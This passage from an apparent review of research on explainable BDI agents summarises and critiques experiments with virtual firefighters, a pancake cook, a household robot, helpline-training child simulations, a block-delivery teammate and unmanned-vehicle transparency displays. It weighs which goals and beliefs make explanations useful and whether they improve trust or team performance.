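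Moving the log to a separate module would avoid this interference, but a programmer could then change how the agent decides and forget to update the explanation. The virtual doctor's annotated rules had the same problem. The researchers concluded that explanation facilities should be built into the programming platform.

Designers also have to decide whether a node such as "extinguish the fire" should be a goal or a plan. A 2APL agent keeps a goal until it achieves or explicitly drops it, so goals are easy to find when someone asks for a reason, but they can persist and interfere with one another. Plans are easier to postpone and resume, but if most of the tree consists of plans, the program can lose track of which plan an action belonged to, especially after an interruption.

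### Which reasons instructors and novices chose

When an agent can give every reason behind an action, someone has to decide which one the trainee should hear. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer asked instructors this question in *A Study into Preferred Explanations of Virtual Agent Behavior* (2009), then asked 20 people who knew little about firefighting in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010). *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, brings together the results of both studies and a third, about a virtual cook making pancakes.

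The eight instructors taught at the Royal Netherlands Navy. Each played a scenario of about 20 minutes in which a fire breaks out on board a ship and the player commands the response. They then received a list of 12 actions by characters in the scenario and explained each one in the way they thought would help trainees most. They wrote 88 explanations, of which 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. The researchers could classify every element as either a belief (52) or a goal (62), though they note that other classifications are possible.

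The instructors then saw four ready-made explanations for each action and chose the most useful. The novices did the same for 16 actions by a leading firefighter at a house fire, after a briefing on the scenario. Four algorithms generated the options for the novices, each taking one item from a different place in the tree:

- The goal directly above the action. For the use of foam in the tree above, this gives "because I want to extinguish the fire".
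- The goal two levels above, here "because I want to handle the incident".
- The belief directly above, which is the condition for the action itself: "because there is no water available".
- The next step. For going to the house, this gives "because I want to put water on the fire afterwards".

None of the instructors' options was about the next step. Instead, they could choose the belief two levels above, which for foam would be "because there is a fire".

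The results depend on how an action is connected to its parent goal. The relations *all*, *seq* and *one* are those of the goal-plan tree. In an *if* relation, the agent performs the action only if it holds certain beliefs. The percentages are shares of each group's choices for actions of that kind, rounded to whole numbers.

| Who chose | Relation to parent goal | Goal above | Goal two above | Belief above | Belief two above | Next step |
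|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | *all* (3 actions) | 33% | 50% | 13% | 4% | not offered |
| Instructors | *seq* (9 actions) | 51% | 21% | 28% | 0% | not offered |
| Novices | *all* (5 actions) | 25% | 16% | 50% | not offered | 9% |
| Novices | *one* (4 actions) | 8% | 8% | 85% | not offered | 0% |
| Novices | *seq* (4 actions) | 43% | 14% | 34% | not offered | 10% |
| Novices | *if* (3 actions) | 2% | 2% | 97% | not offered | 0% |

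The clearest result is that novices preferred an explanation that gave a belief when the action was one of several options or depended on a condition. This is unsurprising given the structure of the tree, since the firefighter has the same goal whether he uses water or foam, and only his belief about water explains why he used foam. The algorithm's answer in the foam example, reached by dropping what everybody knew, is also the kind that 85 per cent of the novices' choices favoured. For steps in a fixed sequence, the condition is often only that the previous step is complete, which tells the listener little, and there the novices were divided between the goal and the belief.

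Harbers and colleagues found that instructors tended to favour explanations that gave goals, while novices tended to favour those that gave beliefs. They suggest that beliefs are harder to guess from the context, so novices gain more from hearing them, and that experts may not realise how easily a trainee can infer a goal. They also consider that the instructors may be right, since instructors know from teaching what helps people learn.

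The difference may be smaller than it looks. The instructors judged no *one* or *if* actions, the types for which novices overwhelmingly preferred beliefs. For *seq* actions, the two groups chose the belief directly above about equally often, 28 and 34 per cent. That leaves the *all* actions, where the instructors' percentages come from only 24 choices, with eight people judging three actions each. The groups also considered different kinds of fire and had different options. So it remains a guess that experts systematically misjudge what trainees need.

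Harbers and colleagues derive guidelines for designers from the three studies. By default, they recommend that an agent explain an action with both the belief and the goal directly above it. Neither firefighting study tested this pair, because every ready-made explanation contained only one item. Support for combining them comes mainly from the pancake study, in which people who could mark items in a diagram of the cook's goals often marked both. The Navy instructors usually gave only one item when they wrote their own explanations.

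One exception covers actions that are one of several options. Under the default rule, someone who cycles to the shop when he could have driven would say that he wants to go to the shop. Harbers and colleagues recommend giving the goal one level higher, which is that he wants to buy ingredients. The argument is convincing, but the votes don't support it, because the novices chose each of the two goals only 8 per cent of the time. In another exception, when an action belongs to an *all* group that is itself a step in a sequence, the explanation should also mention the next step. That rule also relies on the pancake study. The novices in the fire study seldom chose the next step for actions in *all* groups, although the guideline covers only some of those actions.

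Two further guidelines concern the tree rather than the algorithm. Its beliefs and goals should be meaningful, and designers should think carefully about where each action goes, because the same behaviour can come with different explanations, as it did for the virtual job applicant. Harbers and colleagues also suggest adding background beliefs that the agent always holds, just to give it something informative to report. Such a belief is a real condition in the program, and a test like Debrief's, which removes a fact and reruns the decision, would identify it as a factor. But because the agent always holds the belief, it has never changed what the agent did. The explanation is accurate about the program's rules but somewhat overstates how much the agent took into account.

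When an action had important consequences for other characters, the instructors wanted the explanation to include those characters' perspectives. A firefighter's goal tree doesn't provide these because it contains only his own goals and beliefs. Harbers later gave some of her agents a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others, so that their explanations could include what they expected someone else to do.

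### Whether explanations help trainees learn

Instructors predicted which explanations would help trainees, and novices chose the ones they found helpful. Neither group was then tested on whether the explanations made them better at commanding a virtual crew. As a next step, Harbers and colleagues proposed comparing how well trainees understand a scenario they have played when some receive the characters' explanations and others do not.

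Negotiation training is a good place to look for such an effect, because the explanation contains part of the lesson. Harbers and colleagues' job applicant came from a programme that teaches people to explore each other's wishes before bidding. Negotiators often ask only about the other side's positions, such as the salary they want, and forget to ask about the interests behind them, such as having enough money to pay a mortgage. Knowing the interest reveals other solutions, such as a lower monthly salary with a yearly bonus. If the applicant explains after the session that he insisted on a 40-hour week because he needs time to prepare a long trip, the trainee learns what he should have found out by asking.

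When Harbers evaluated her approach in negotiation training, participants reported that the agent's explanations had increased their understanding of its motives. This is more direct evidence than the results of a whole training course, because participants judged the explanations specifically. But they reported only perceived understanding, and a participant who feels she understands the agent may still fail to ask about interests in the next negotiation.

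Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2012) studied learning itself in *Virtual Reality Negotiation Training Increases Negotiation Knowledge and Skill*. Their result concerns the training and doesn't show what the agent's explanations contributed, because people may learn to negotiate simply by practising on a virtual opponent. To find out, the experimenters would have to compare a group trained with an agent that gives its reasons and a group trained with the same agent giving none.

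The largest trial involved a different kind of conversation, between a child and a helpline volunteer. The Dutch children's helpline, De Kindertelefoon, depends on trained volunteers. It handled about 900 conversations a day in 2024 and trained some 300 new volunteers. In *Interactive Simulation-Based Learning Tools for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors*, Al Owayyed (2026) studied whether people could practise on Lilobot, a virtual child who contacts a helpline by text chat because of bullying. Trainees learn to lead the child through five phases, from building rapport to closing the conversation.

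Lilobot is a BDI agent that plays a child, and the trainee's messages change its beliefs. When the trainee correctly sums up what the child has said, Lilobot's belief that it can trust the trainee becomes stronger. Its beliefs determine which desire is active, so it wants to keep talking if it trusts the trainee and to end the chat if the trainee has shown little empathy. Al Owayyed cites earlier work in which trainees could tell from a character's behaviour, such as leaving the conversation, that they had made a mistake, but still wanted to know what had gone wrong. Explaining the child's beliefs and desires could help them understand the mistake.

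The randomised trial had four groups, and everyone first watched a video about the five phases. One group received nothing more, a second practised with Lilobot alone, a third could also get feedback, and a fourth had Lilobot, feedback and written reflection questions. The three Lilobot groups practised in five sessions, one every third day. Of 738 people recruited through an online platform, 346 finished and entered the analysis, with 66 in each of the first two groups, 64 in the third and 150 in the fourth.

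Practice with Lilobot improved learning, and adding feedback improved knowledge and performance considerably. The reflection questions improved how well participants wrote about their learning, but their performance rose less than with feedback alone. The comparison between the second and third groups is the relevant one for explanation, because feedback included the child's reasons. During the chat, trainees could click on eight options, including one that displayed the child's current desire and another that explained what the child was thinking or feeling, based on its beliefs. A report after the conversation could also link a trainee's mistake to its consequence, such as the child leaving because it did not trust the trainee.

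The other six options had little to do with the child's reasons. They showed progress through the current phase, suggested what to write next, identified messages that belonged in a different phase and summarised the five phases. They also let trainees take back their last message or restart the phase. The trial therefore tested the explanations together with these features, and coaching alone could account for the gain. According to Al Owayyed, trainees who practised with ClientBot, a simulated patient, also did better with feedback, which covered the skills they had used and the one to try next.

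Al Owayyed also set out to examine how trainees used different levels of feedback, but these levels also mix explanation with coaching. Feedback on the process includes the child's desire, the progress display and the check on misplaced messages. Feedback on the task includes an explanation of the child's beliefs and hints for the next message. Testing the effect of explanation separately would need only a small change to the same system. Two groups would get all the coaching, and one of them would also see the child's beliefs and desires.

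A second experiment by Al Owayyed comes closer to that design. The virtual child had explicit values, such as security or power, that influenced its beliefs, intentions and actions. For example, a bullied child who values power and achievement may want to hit back. The 193 participants practised with one of three versions: a child without explicit values, a child with them, or a child with them plus feedback explaining how its values affected its thinking. The study tested whether participants could recognise the child's values, how aligned they felt with the child, and how well they understood how its values had influenced the conversation.

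The second and third versions differ only in the feedback about values, so comparing them would test a form of explanation. The child with values did better than the child without them, especially when the feedback was included. But Al Owayyed reports this result relative to the child without values, and the third version differs from that one in both how the child behaves and what the trainee learns about its motives. Its advantage over the first version therefore cannot, on its own, show how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

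## A pancake cook and a kitchen robot: which reason users want to hear

The firefighting studies did not settle whether it helps a listener more to hear an agent's goal or its belief. Two experiments set in kitchens seem to give opposite answers. In 2010, people who rated a virtual pancake cook's explanations slightly preferred those that gave its goals. In 2025, people who rated a household robot's explanations found its overall goal almost useless and rated highly the circumstances that had led to its action. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the listeners already knew.

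### The pancake cook

In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues asked whether an agent can produce useful explanations from the history of its own beliefs and goals, without a designer writing extra material. They built a pancake cook in GOAL, a language for programming agents with explicit beliefs and goals. They chose pancakes because it is easy to find people who count as experts at making them. Later work on explaining why an agent did one thing instead of another reused the scenario.

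Like the algorithms for the virtual firefighters, each of their three methods takes a single item from the agent's goal tree. A small tree for such a cook might look like this:

- Goal: make pancakes (do both in order)
  - Goal: prepare the batter (do both in order)
    - Goal: combine the ingredients (do all three in any order)
      - Action: add the flour
      - Action: add the milk
      - Action: add the eggs
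    - Action: whisk the batter
  - Goal: fry the pancakes

If someone asks why the cook added the milk, the three methods give these answers:

- The parent goal: "because I want to combine the ingredients".
- The enabling belief: "because there is no milk in the bowl yet".
- The next goal or action: "because I want to whisk the batter afterwards".

An enabling belief differs from the "enabling factors" in Malle's theory, which *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents* in the GOAL documentation describes as the skills that allow someone to do what they intend. The cook's ability to pour would be an enabling factor, and none of the three methods includes it.

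All 30 participants knew how to make pancakes. After a briefing, they explained 11 of the cook's actions in their own words, as they would to a student cook. They then rated ready-made explanations of the same actions for naturalness and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten people saw only parent goals, ten only enabling beliefs and ten only next steps. At the end, everyone saw the cook's goal tree and marked the items they would have used themselves.

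Harbers and colleagues give the average usefulness scores for each relation between an action and its parent goal, leaving out one of the 11 actions:

| Explanation | *all* (3 actions) | *one* (3 actions) | *seq* (4 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent goal | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Enabling belief | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Next goal or action | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Over all ten actions, the average scores are about 3.0 for the parent goal, 2.6 for the enabling belief and 2.3 for the next step. Broekens and colleagues describe the parent goal as only slightly better on average, which is fair because a different group of ten people rated each method, and a few strict raters in one group could account for much of the gap. Even the best method barely reached 3, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 5, although Harbers and colleagues say that the best scores are not low because they exceed an average of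 2.5.

Explanations that gave the next step scored badly except for actions of type *all*, where they scored highest. This may be because the three ingredients can be added in any order, so the next step after adding the milk is whisking, which is the purpose of adding all three. In a fixed sequence, the next step may be just another item on the list. Harbers and colleagues also point out that a designer can often model the same two tasks either as neighbours or as goal and subgoal. For example, going to the head officer can be a step before reporting to him or part of reporting to him. The same sentence is then a next-step explanation in one tree and a parent-goal explanation in the other, so the three methods are less distinct than they look.

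Broekens and colleagues expected the best method to depend on the type of action. The ratings did depend on the combination of action and method, but not in the pattern they had predicted. A designer therefore can't use the table as a rule for picking an explanation from the type of node.

Participants marked 1.7 items in the tree on average, or 1.5 without one person who marked far more than the others. They often marked a belief and a goal together. Broekens and colleagues concluded that every action seemed to need at least one item besides its parent goal. For a step in a sequence, the extra item was the step's enabling condition. For a choice between options, the extra items were the enabling condition and the parent goal's condition. For an action that starts a new phase of the task, they suggested giving the parent goal with the condition that made the cook adopt it.

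A belief scored lower than a goal as the only explanation in one half of the experiment, but people added beliefs in the other half, where they could combine explanations. "There is no milk in the bowl yet" is a poor answer by itself because the listener has to work out why the bowl should have milk in it. Together with the goal of combining the ingredients, it explains why the cook acted now.

### Six explanations for a surprising robot

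Wang and colleagues surveyed 33 volunteers from several academic institutions, most of them aged 25 to 34. Participants saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot and read about household tasks in which the robot did something they would probably not expect. Each person responded to at least three of the six scenarios.

In the main example, a user tells the robot to clear some dirty cups off a table and put them in the dishwasher. Because the table is nearer to the robot than the dishwasher is, the user expects it to start at the table. Instead, it goes to the dishwasher and opens it.

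For each surprising action, participants rated the usefulness of six explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The middle column shows roughly what the six types would look like in the dishwasher case.

| What the explanation contains | For the dishwasher | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | "I want to put the cups in the dishwasher." | 1.59 |
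| Key contextual factors | "The dishwasher is closed, so I have to open it." | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | The same, and "then I will go to the table." | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | "The cups are on the table, the dishwasher is closed, and I cannot open it while holding anything." | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I will open the dishwasher, go to the table, pick up the cups and load them." | 3.34 |

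Wang and colleagues conclude that users want the few circumstances that mattered, and that extra details make an explanation less useful. The first claim is well supported, since nearly three points separate the key factors from the high-level goal. The second rests on much smaller gaps, such as 0.3 between the key factors with and without a redundant action, and the researchers report no significance test for these gaps.

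### Whether the listener already knew the goal

The goal that scored 1.59 was the task itself. Each scenario described the robot's task to participants, and in the dishwasher example the user had just given the order, so hearing that the robot wants to load the cups tells her nothing new. This would explain why the goal scored almost exactly as low as a sentence repeating the action.

The parent goal in the pancake study is directly above the action in the goal hierarchy, and can be a subgoal that nobody has mentioned. A student cook who asks about the milk may not know that the ingredients have to be together before whisking starts. On this account, a goal is useful in an explanation if the listener doesn't already know it, and the two studies' results differ because they tested different goals.

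One problem with this account is that the people who rated the pancake explanations were not students. They knew how to make pancakes and could probably have guessed the cook's subgoals. They may have rated on behalf of the student cook they had just been writing for, but that is a guess. A score of 3.0 would fit an explanation from which they learned only a little.

A larger survey provides a better test because it also concerned a household robot. In 2024, Kopecka, Such and Luck reported the ratings of 468 people in the UK in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions by a domestic robot, one to a page, each with a single explanation. Seven explanations gave the robot's belief, seven its goal, seven both, and seven only restated the action. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7, so the total for each type could range from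 7 to 49.

The median total score was 42 for belief and goal together, 38 for the belief, 36 for the goal and 20 for the restated action. Every difference was significant except the one between the belief and the goal. When Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's score for the restated action, to remove a general tendency to like whatever the robot says, the belief scored slightly higher than the goal.

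A goal was much better than a restated action in Kopecka and colleagues' survey, while the two were practically equal in Wang and colleagues' survey. One of Kopecka and colleagues' items shows a likely reason. A robot has prepared a meal, and the belief it gives as its reason is that it was close to a usual mealtime. The robot has a general goal of meeting the user's needs, and the item doesn't mention an order, so readers may not know what the robot was trying to achieve until it tells them.

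This supports the idea that users discount a goal they already know, but the two surveys differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues' participants rated six explanations of the same action. An explanation that adds nothing looks worse next to one that resolves the puzzle, which alone could push the high-level goal towards the bottom of the scale. Kopecka and colleagues' participants never saw two explanations of one action, and the actions in their survey were not chosen to be surprising. To separate these effects, an experimenter could keep the dishwasher scenario and tell only half the participants about the order. The other half would imagine walking into the kitchen as the robot passes the cups. If prior knowledge matters, the goal should score well with the second group and badly with the first.

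The kinds of belief also differ between the studies. In a recipe, as in the firefighters' fixed sequences, the condition for a step is often only a belief about the agent's own progress, which makes a weak explanation. The closed dishwasher is a fact about the kitchen that the user may have overlooked, and it is the reason for the detour. Calling both of them beliefs hides that the first only keeps the steps in order, while the second changes what the agent does.

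Goals and beliefs also compete less than the scores suggest. In the dishwasher example, the explanation that Wang and colleagues recommend includes the intention to open the door, which is also a goal, though a nearer one than loading the cups. This intention and the belief that the door is closed form much the same pair that the pancake raters marked in the tree, and that 64 per cent of Kopecka and colleagues' participants rated highest or joint highest. A sensible reading of the three studies is that designers should give the belief that made the difference and the nearest goal that the listener doesn't already know.

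### When the robot should explain

A robot that explained every step would soon be a nuisance, so Wang and colleagues also asked their participants how surprised they were by each action, from 1 to 5, and whether they would want the robot to explain it. They fitted a logistic regression to 120 answers. In this model, the odds of wanting an explanation, meaning the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, depend on the surprise rating s:

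odds = 0.22 × 3.30^s

Each extra point of surprise multiplies the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Wang and colleagues describe this as making people more than three times as likely to want an explanation, but tripling the odds does not triple the probability. If s is the rating itself, the formula gives a probability of about 42 per cent for someone who is not surprised at all, 71 per cent at a rating of 2, 89 per cent at 3 and 99 per cent at 5. Most of the increase happens at the lower end of the scale, and above that nearly everyone wants an explanation.

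The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain. The 120 answers come from only 33 people, and the model has no term for the person who answered, so someone who always wants explanations counts as several people. The scenarios also contained only actions the researchers expected to be surprising, so the 42 per cent for unsurprised people doesn't apply to a robot's routine actions, such as wiping a table when asked.

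Other work is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people expected explanations more after errors or unexpected behaviour than after routine success. They also cite a comparison of explaining always, on request and never in a virtual search-and-rescue task, where well-timed explanations improved the team's performance. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, writes that an artificial agent most probably needs to explain itself at the start of an interaction and when something unexpected happens.

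Wang and colleagues' first algorithm covers both situations with one simple device. For every action a, the robot keeps a set N(a) of the actions that it assumes the user expects to follow a. When it adopts a plan with the steps a₁, …, aₙ, it does the following:

1. It takes each pair of neighbouring steps and checks whether the second, aᵢ₊₁, is in N(aᵢ).
2. If it is not, the robot marks aᵢ₊₁ as surprising and will explain it before carrying it out.
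3. It adds aᵢ₊₁ to N(aᵢ), so that the same pair does not trigger an explanation again.

If the sets are initially empty, the robot explains each new pair once and gradually stops explaining. A designer can also fill them in advance with pairs that belong together, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can keep separate sets for each user. Wang and colleagues give the example of one person who ordered the robot to clean the kitchen and another who doesn't know why it is going there.

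The sets are a very simple model of what a person expects, and they take only the previous step into account. Going from the hallway to the dishwasher may be normal when the robot is carrying cups and puzzling when it isn't, but N doesn't distinguish the two cases. The robot also assumes that a user who has seen a pair once will understand it from then on. If it explains on Monday that it went to the dishwasher first because the door was closed, and on Friday it makes the same detour because the machine is leaking, the pair no longer counts as surprising, so the robot doesn't tell the user about the leak.

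The published pseudocode also has a gap. It compares only steps within the same plan, so it never checks the first step of a new plan against the robot's previous action. Going to the dishwasher appears to be the first step of the plan for opening it. If so, the algorithm would not flag the action that puzzled the user. The researchers' description of the idea avoids this problem because the robot checks each action against the previous one. A programmer could fix the code by including the last action of the earlier plan in the comparison.

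### What the robot should include

The second algorithm puts the explanation together from the plans that are active at that moment. The robot may, for example, be opening the dishwasher as part of storing a used cup. As before, γ(π) is the context condition of plan π. The algorithm has three steps:

1. It collects the context conditions along the chain of active plans into a set Γ.
2. Starting from the surprising action, it goes forward through the current plan until it finds a step whose effect changes something in Γ.
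3. It returns Γ and all the steps from the surprising action up to that one.

In the dishwasher example, Γ should contain the belief that the door is closed. Going to the dishwasher doesn't change that belief, but the next step, opening the door, does. The algorithm therefore stops at that step and produces something like "The dishwasher door is closed, so I am going there to open it". It leaves out the later steps, which fits the lower scores for explanations with redundant actions.

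The formula in the paper is Γᵢ = ⋃ γ(π) for all π in P(πᵢ), where P(πᵢ) is the set of plans above the current plan πᵢ. Read literally, this excludes the current plan's own condition. The natural condition for the plan that opens the door is that the door is closed, and the formula would then miss the one belief that the explanation needs. In the surrounding text, Wang and colleagues describe the conditions of the parent plans as "also important", so they presumably meant to include both. Adding γ(πᵢ) to the union would fix this.

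These explanations are probably faithful, because the robot could not have adopted its plans without believing the conditions it reports. But the algorithm reports every condition, including those the user can already see or doesn't care about. With three or four nested plans, Γ could become the kind of long belief list that participants rated below the key factors. Harbers's algorithm for the firefighters left out what the trainee presumably knew, and a similar filter would help here.

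The algorithm also adapts to the user only in deciding when to speak, not what to say. Someone who comes in late may get an explanation that the person who gave the order does not. The latecomer would learn that the robot is opening a closed dishwasher but still not know that it is about to load the cups. The high-level goal, which participants rated 1.59, could well be the most useful thing to add for this person.

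Even the user who gave the order may not be satisfied. She was surprised that the robot went to the dishwasher before the table. The closed door explains why it had to open the dishwasher, but not why it did so first. The missing reason is that the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding items, which one of the longer belief explanations in the questionnaire mentions. If the programmer has put that reason only into the order of the steps, as with the order of the firefighter's rules, no context condition contains it and the algorithm cannot find it.

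Wang and colleagues implemented both algorithms for a simulated household robot in Jason, a widely used BDI platform. This shows that the method fits into an ordinary BDI program. The survey came first and the algorithms were based on its results, so nobody rated the explanations the algorithms generated. The researchers leave trials with real robots and a wider range of users to future work.

The ratings are evidence of what people prefer, or feel they understand, when they read about an imagined scene. Kopecka and colleagues found that people with a more positive attitude to the robot rated all four types of explanation as more useful, including the one that only repeated the action. Repeating the action cannot have helped them understand anything, so part of each score reflects how much they liked the robot.

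Neither the pancake study nor the kitchen survey asked participants to predict what the agent would do next, which would have tested their understanding directly. With the dishwasher, an experimenter could ask what the robot will do if the door is already open. People told about the closed door should answer that it will go straight to the table, while those told only the high-level goal would have to guess. A harder question is what the robot will do first when it has to put a plate from the table into a closed cupboard. People who know that it can't open doors with its hands full can work out that it will open the cupboard first, but those told only that the dishwasher door is closed don't have enough information to do so.

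## Explaining teammates and unmanned vehicles in human-agent teams

The people who rated the kitchen robot's explanations had only read about it. A person who works with an agent also has to act on her understanding of it, for example by choosing which room to search or which plan to approve. If explanations improve that understanding, the team should finish sooner or make fewer mistakes, which researchers can measure. In most experiments so far, people preferred working with an agent that explained itself, but their teams performed no better. The main exceptions are experiments in which operators had to judge an agent's plans.

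### Why explanations should help a team

In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues start from interdependence, where one team member's work depends on another's and the two have to coordinate. For example, a player may be able to begin one subtask only after a teammate has finished a different one. Research on human teams suggests that people coordinate well when they have shared mental models, meaning similar ideas of the task and of what each member knows, can do and intends. Someone who knows what a teammate is about to do can fit her own work around it.

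An agent is harder to predict than a person. People can infer a good deal about a teammate's memory and working speed just from knowing that the teammate is human, but agents vary widely. An agent that reports its goals and intentions gives people some of the knowledge they lack.

Harbers and colleagues also argue that insight into an agent's reasoning increases its teammate's trust, so she is more willing to plan around what it tells her. For example, when the agent announces that it will deliver the orange block, she will leave that block alone only if she believes the announcement.

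Better predictions help only if the person would otherwise have guessed wrongly and can still change her plans. More trust helps only if the agent is reliable. Otherwise, the player will leave blocks for it that it never delivers.

### Delivering coloured blocks with an agent

Harbers and colleagues tested the argument in Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which players deliver coloured blocks from several rooms to a drop zone in a fixed order, as fast as they can. Players cannot see each other, and they see the blocks in a room only while they are inside it. Each player can carry one block at a time, and only one player at a time can enter a room. A status bar shows everyone which blocks the team still has to deliver.

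Players depend on each other mainly because they can easily duplicate a teammate's work. One may search a room the other has just left, or fetch a red block when the other is already carrying one. To avoid this, they send messages about where they are, what they have seen and what they plan to do.

The agent was a BDI program written in GOAL, the language also used for the pancake cook. Under one rule, if it had the goal of delivering the sequence and believed that it was free and knew where to find a block it could pick up, it adopted the goal of delivering that block. If it knew of no such block, another rule gave it the goal of checking the next room that nobody had checked or was checking. It also took account of its human teammate's messages, and moved on to the next block if the human announced a delivery.

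Harbers and colleagues controlled what the agent told its teammate through three policies, which they could switch on and off without changing how it chose its actions. Under the first, the agent reported what it saw, such as "Room B2 is empty", and under the second, what it did, such as "I picked up a red block". The third added the goal behind an action, as in "I am going to Room C2 to deliver a light green block". The agent followed all three policies in the explanation condition and only the first two in the other. It therefore sent updates equally often in both, and the difference was an extra clause stating its goal. The explanations should have been faithful, since they came from goals the agent had adopted through its own rules.

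Sixteen people, with an average age of 27, first practised alone. Each then played one session with explanations and one without, in an order that varied between participants, and delivered six blocks with the agent each time. The teams took 596 seconds on average with explanations and 593 seconds without them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.95).

The questionnaire results were more favourable. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their agreement that they had a good idea of what the agent was doing at 6.1 with explanations and 5.1 without, a significant difference. They also rated the agent's and the team's performance slightly higher with explanations, but these differences could be due to chance. With explanations, 15 of the 16 participants thought the agent gave the right amount of information, whereas without them, 10 thought it gave too little.

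Explanations barely raised participants' agreement that they understood the reasons behind the agent's behaviour (5.9 with explanations, 5.7 without). Although the extra clause gave only a reason, it mainly improved participants' sense of what the agent was doing. This is probably because "I'm going to Room C1" describes a movement, while "to search for an orange block" identifies the activity that the movement is part of.

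Another result is hard to interpret. Participants' ratings of performance sometimes correlated negatively with actual performance, for example at −0.55 for team performance with explanations. Harbers and colleagues took this to mean that people had judged performance badly. But they measured performance as completion time, where lower is better, and do not mention reversing the scale. If they used the raw times, a negative correlation means that people in faster teams gave higher ratings, and so judged correctly.

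They suggest five reasons why the explanations did not make the teams faster. Reading them may have taken time, especially when a player had to enter a room, pick up a block and report it at the same time. Several participants had assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so the explanations could not help them adapt any sooner. Chance may have hidden an effect, since some people confused yellow with light green and others were lucky in finding blocks. The task may have been too simple, because players could usually work out the agent's purpose from its actions. The agent also gave only its goals, and information about its strategy might have been more useful.

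The simple task and the assumption of cooperation imply that participants already knew most of the information in the explanations. If the status bar showed light green as the next colour and the agent had reported a light green block in Room C2, a player did not need to hear why the agent was going there. Similarly, the user who had ordered the kitchen robot to load the cups learned nothing from hearing its goal.

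The experiment also gave explanations little chance to have an effect by increasing trust. Harbers and colleagues told participants that the agent might behave in any way but would not lie, so participants had reason to believe its announcements in both conditions. The questionnaire did not cover trust, which the researchers planned to measure in later work.

They doubt that more participants would have changed the result for completion time, since the two averages were so close. But 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Participants were 45 seconds faster in their second session than in their first, and even that difference was not significant (p = 0.26). If explanations had saved the team half a minute, the experiment could easily have failed to detect it.

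### Showing an operator the agent's plan

In Blocks World, the agent is an equal teammate. Military researchers have also studied operators who direct several unmanned vehicles with an agent's help and must decide whether to accept its recommended plans.

For such displays, Jessie Chen and colleagues developed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Situation awareness means perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The model sorts the information an agent should show its operator into three levels that follow these steps. It also draws on the BDI idea of explaining an agent by its beliefs, goals and plans. The example in the table is invented.

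| Level | What the display shows | Nearest BDI terms | Example: a drone sent to inspect a pier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and current plan | Goal, intention | Drone 2 is flying along the coast to inspect the north pier. |
| 2 | Reasoning behind the plan | Belief, context condition | Drone 2 is the nearest, and there is a storm on the direct route. |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes | No direct equivalent | It should arrive in six minutes, with a one in ten chance of delay. |

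Level 3 goes beyond what a basic BDI agent can report. The actions in a goal-plan tree have post-conditions, which describe what should be true afterwards, but the tree does not contain travel times or probabilities of delay. For the agent to display these, a designer has to add a component that predicts them.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants played an operator who carried out missions by giving orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Each participant used the interface at three levels of transparency, and the researchers measured performance, trust and workload.

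Performance in such a task depends on operators accepting the agent's good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones. Operators who simply trusted the agent more would accept more of both. A display helps overall only if operators can use it to tell good plans from bad ones.

Verhagen (2026) reviews Mercado and colleagues' experiment alongside similar ones in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology. Verhagen reports that the experiments largely found that operators performed better and trusted the agent more when it shared more of its reasoning, with no increase in workload. In the dissertation's introduction, Verhagen is more cautious and warns that transparency can also have a bad effect on workload.

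Tests of other interfaces based on the SAT model gave similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes an interface for foot soldiers working with a ground robot and another for an operator managing a team of robotic vehicles through an agent. In user tests, as transparency increased, the human and agent performed better together and participants' trust more closely matched what the agent deserved. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which transparency improved operators' performance and increased their trust, but adding the agent's uncertainty to the display did not increase trust further. This is reasonable, because an operator who learns that the agent is unsure has a reason to check its plan before trusting it.

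The SAT model specifies what the operator sees, so an agent does not have to be a BDI program to meet it. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the agent recommended plans, which it could do by any method, including a fixed script. The results are therefore evidence that seeing goals, reasons and predictions helps operators. They do not show that a BDI agent is better at providing these, or that the displayed reasons were the ones that produced the recommendation. An operator could do well with a display written by someone who knew the right answer. In real use, however, a display whose reasons differ from the program's would not help her notice when the agent's reasoning is wrong.

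The operators' task also differs from the block game in a way that could explain the different results. The operator has to decide whether the agent's plan is good, and the reasons for the plan bear directly on that decision. In the block game, the player doesn't have to approve the agent's choice of room, so the agent's reasons matter to her only if they change where she goes next.

### Searching for victims with a robot that gives reasons

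Verhagen distinguishes transparency (disclosing information) from explainability (clarifying it, for example by adding a reason). Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) compared the two in one of the Delft experiments, which is also a chapter of the dissertation. Each of 72 participants had ten minutes to find eight victims in a building and bring them to safety in a given order, working with a virtual robot teammate called RescueBot.

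There were four versions of RescueBot, and each participant met only one of them:

- The silent version sent a message only when it needed the person's help.
- The transparent version reported what it was doing and had found, for example that it was moving to a certain area.
- The explainable version added a reason, for example that this was the closest unsearched area.
- The adaptive version gave most reasons only once, and in the last five minutes it sent only the most important messages.

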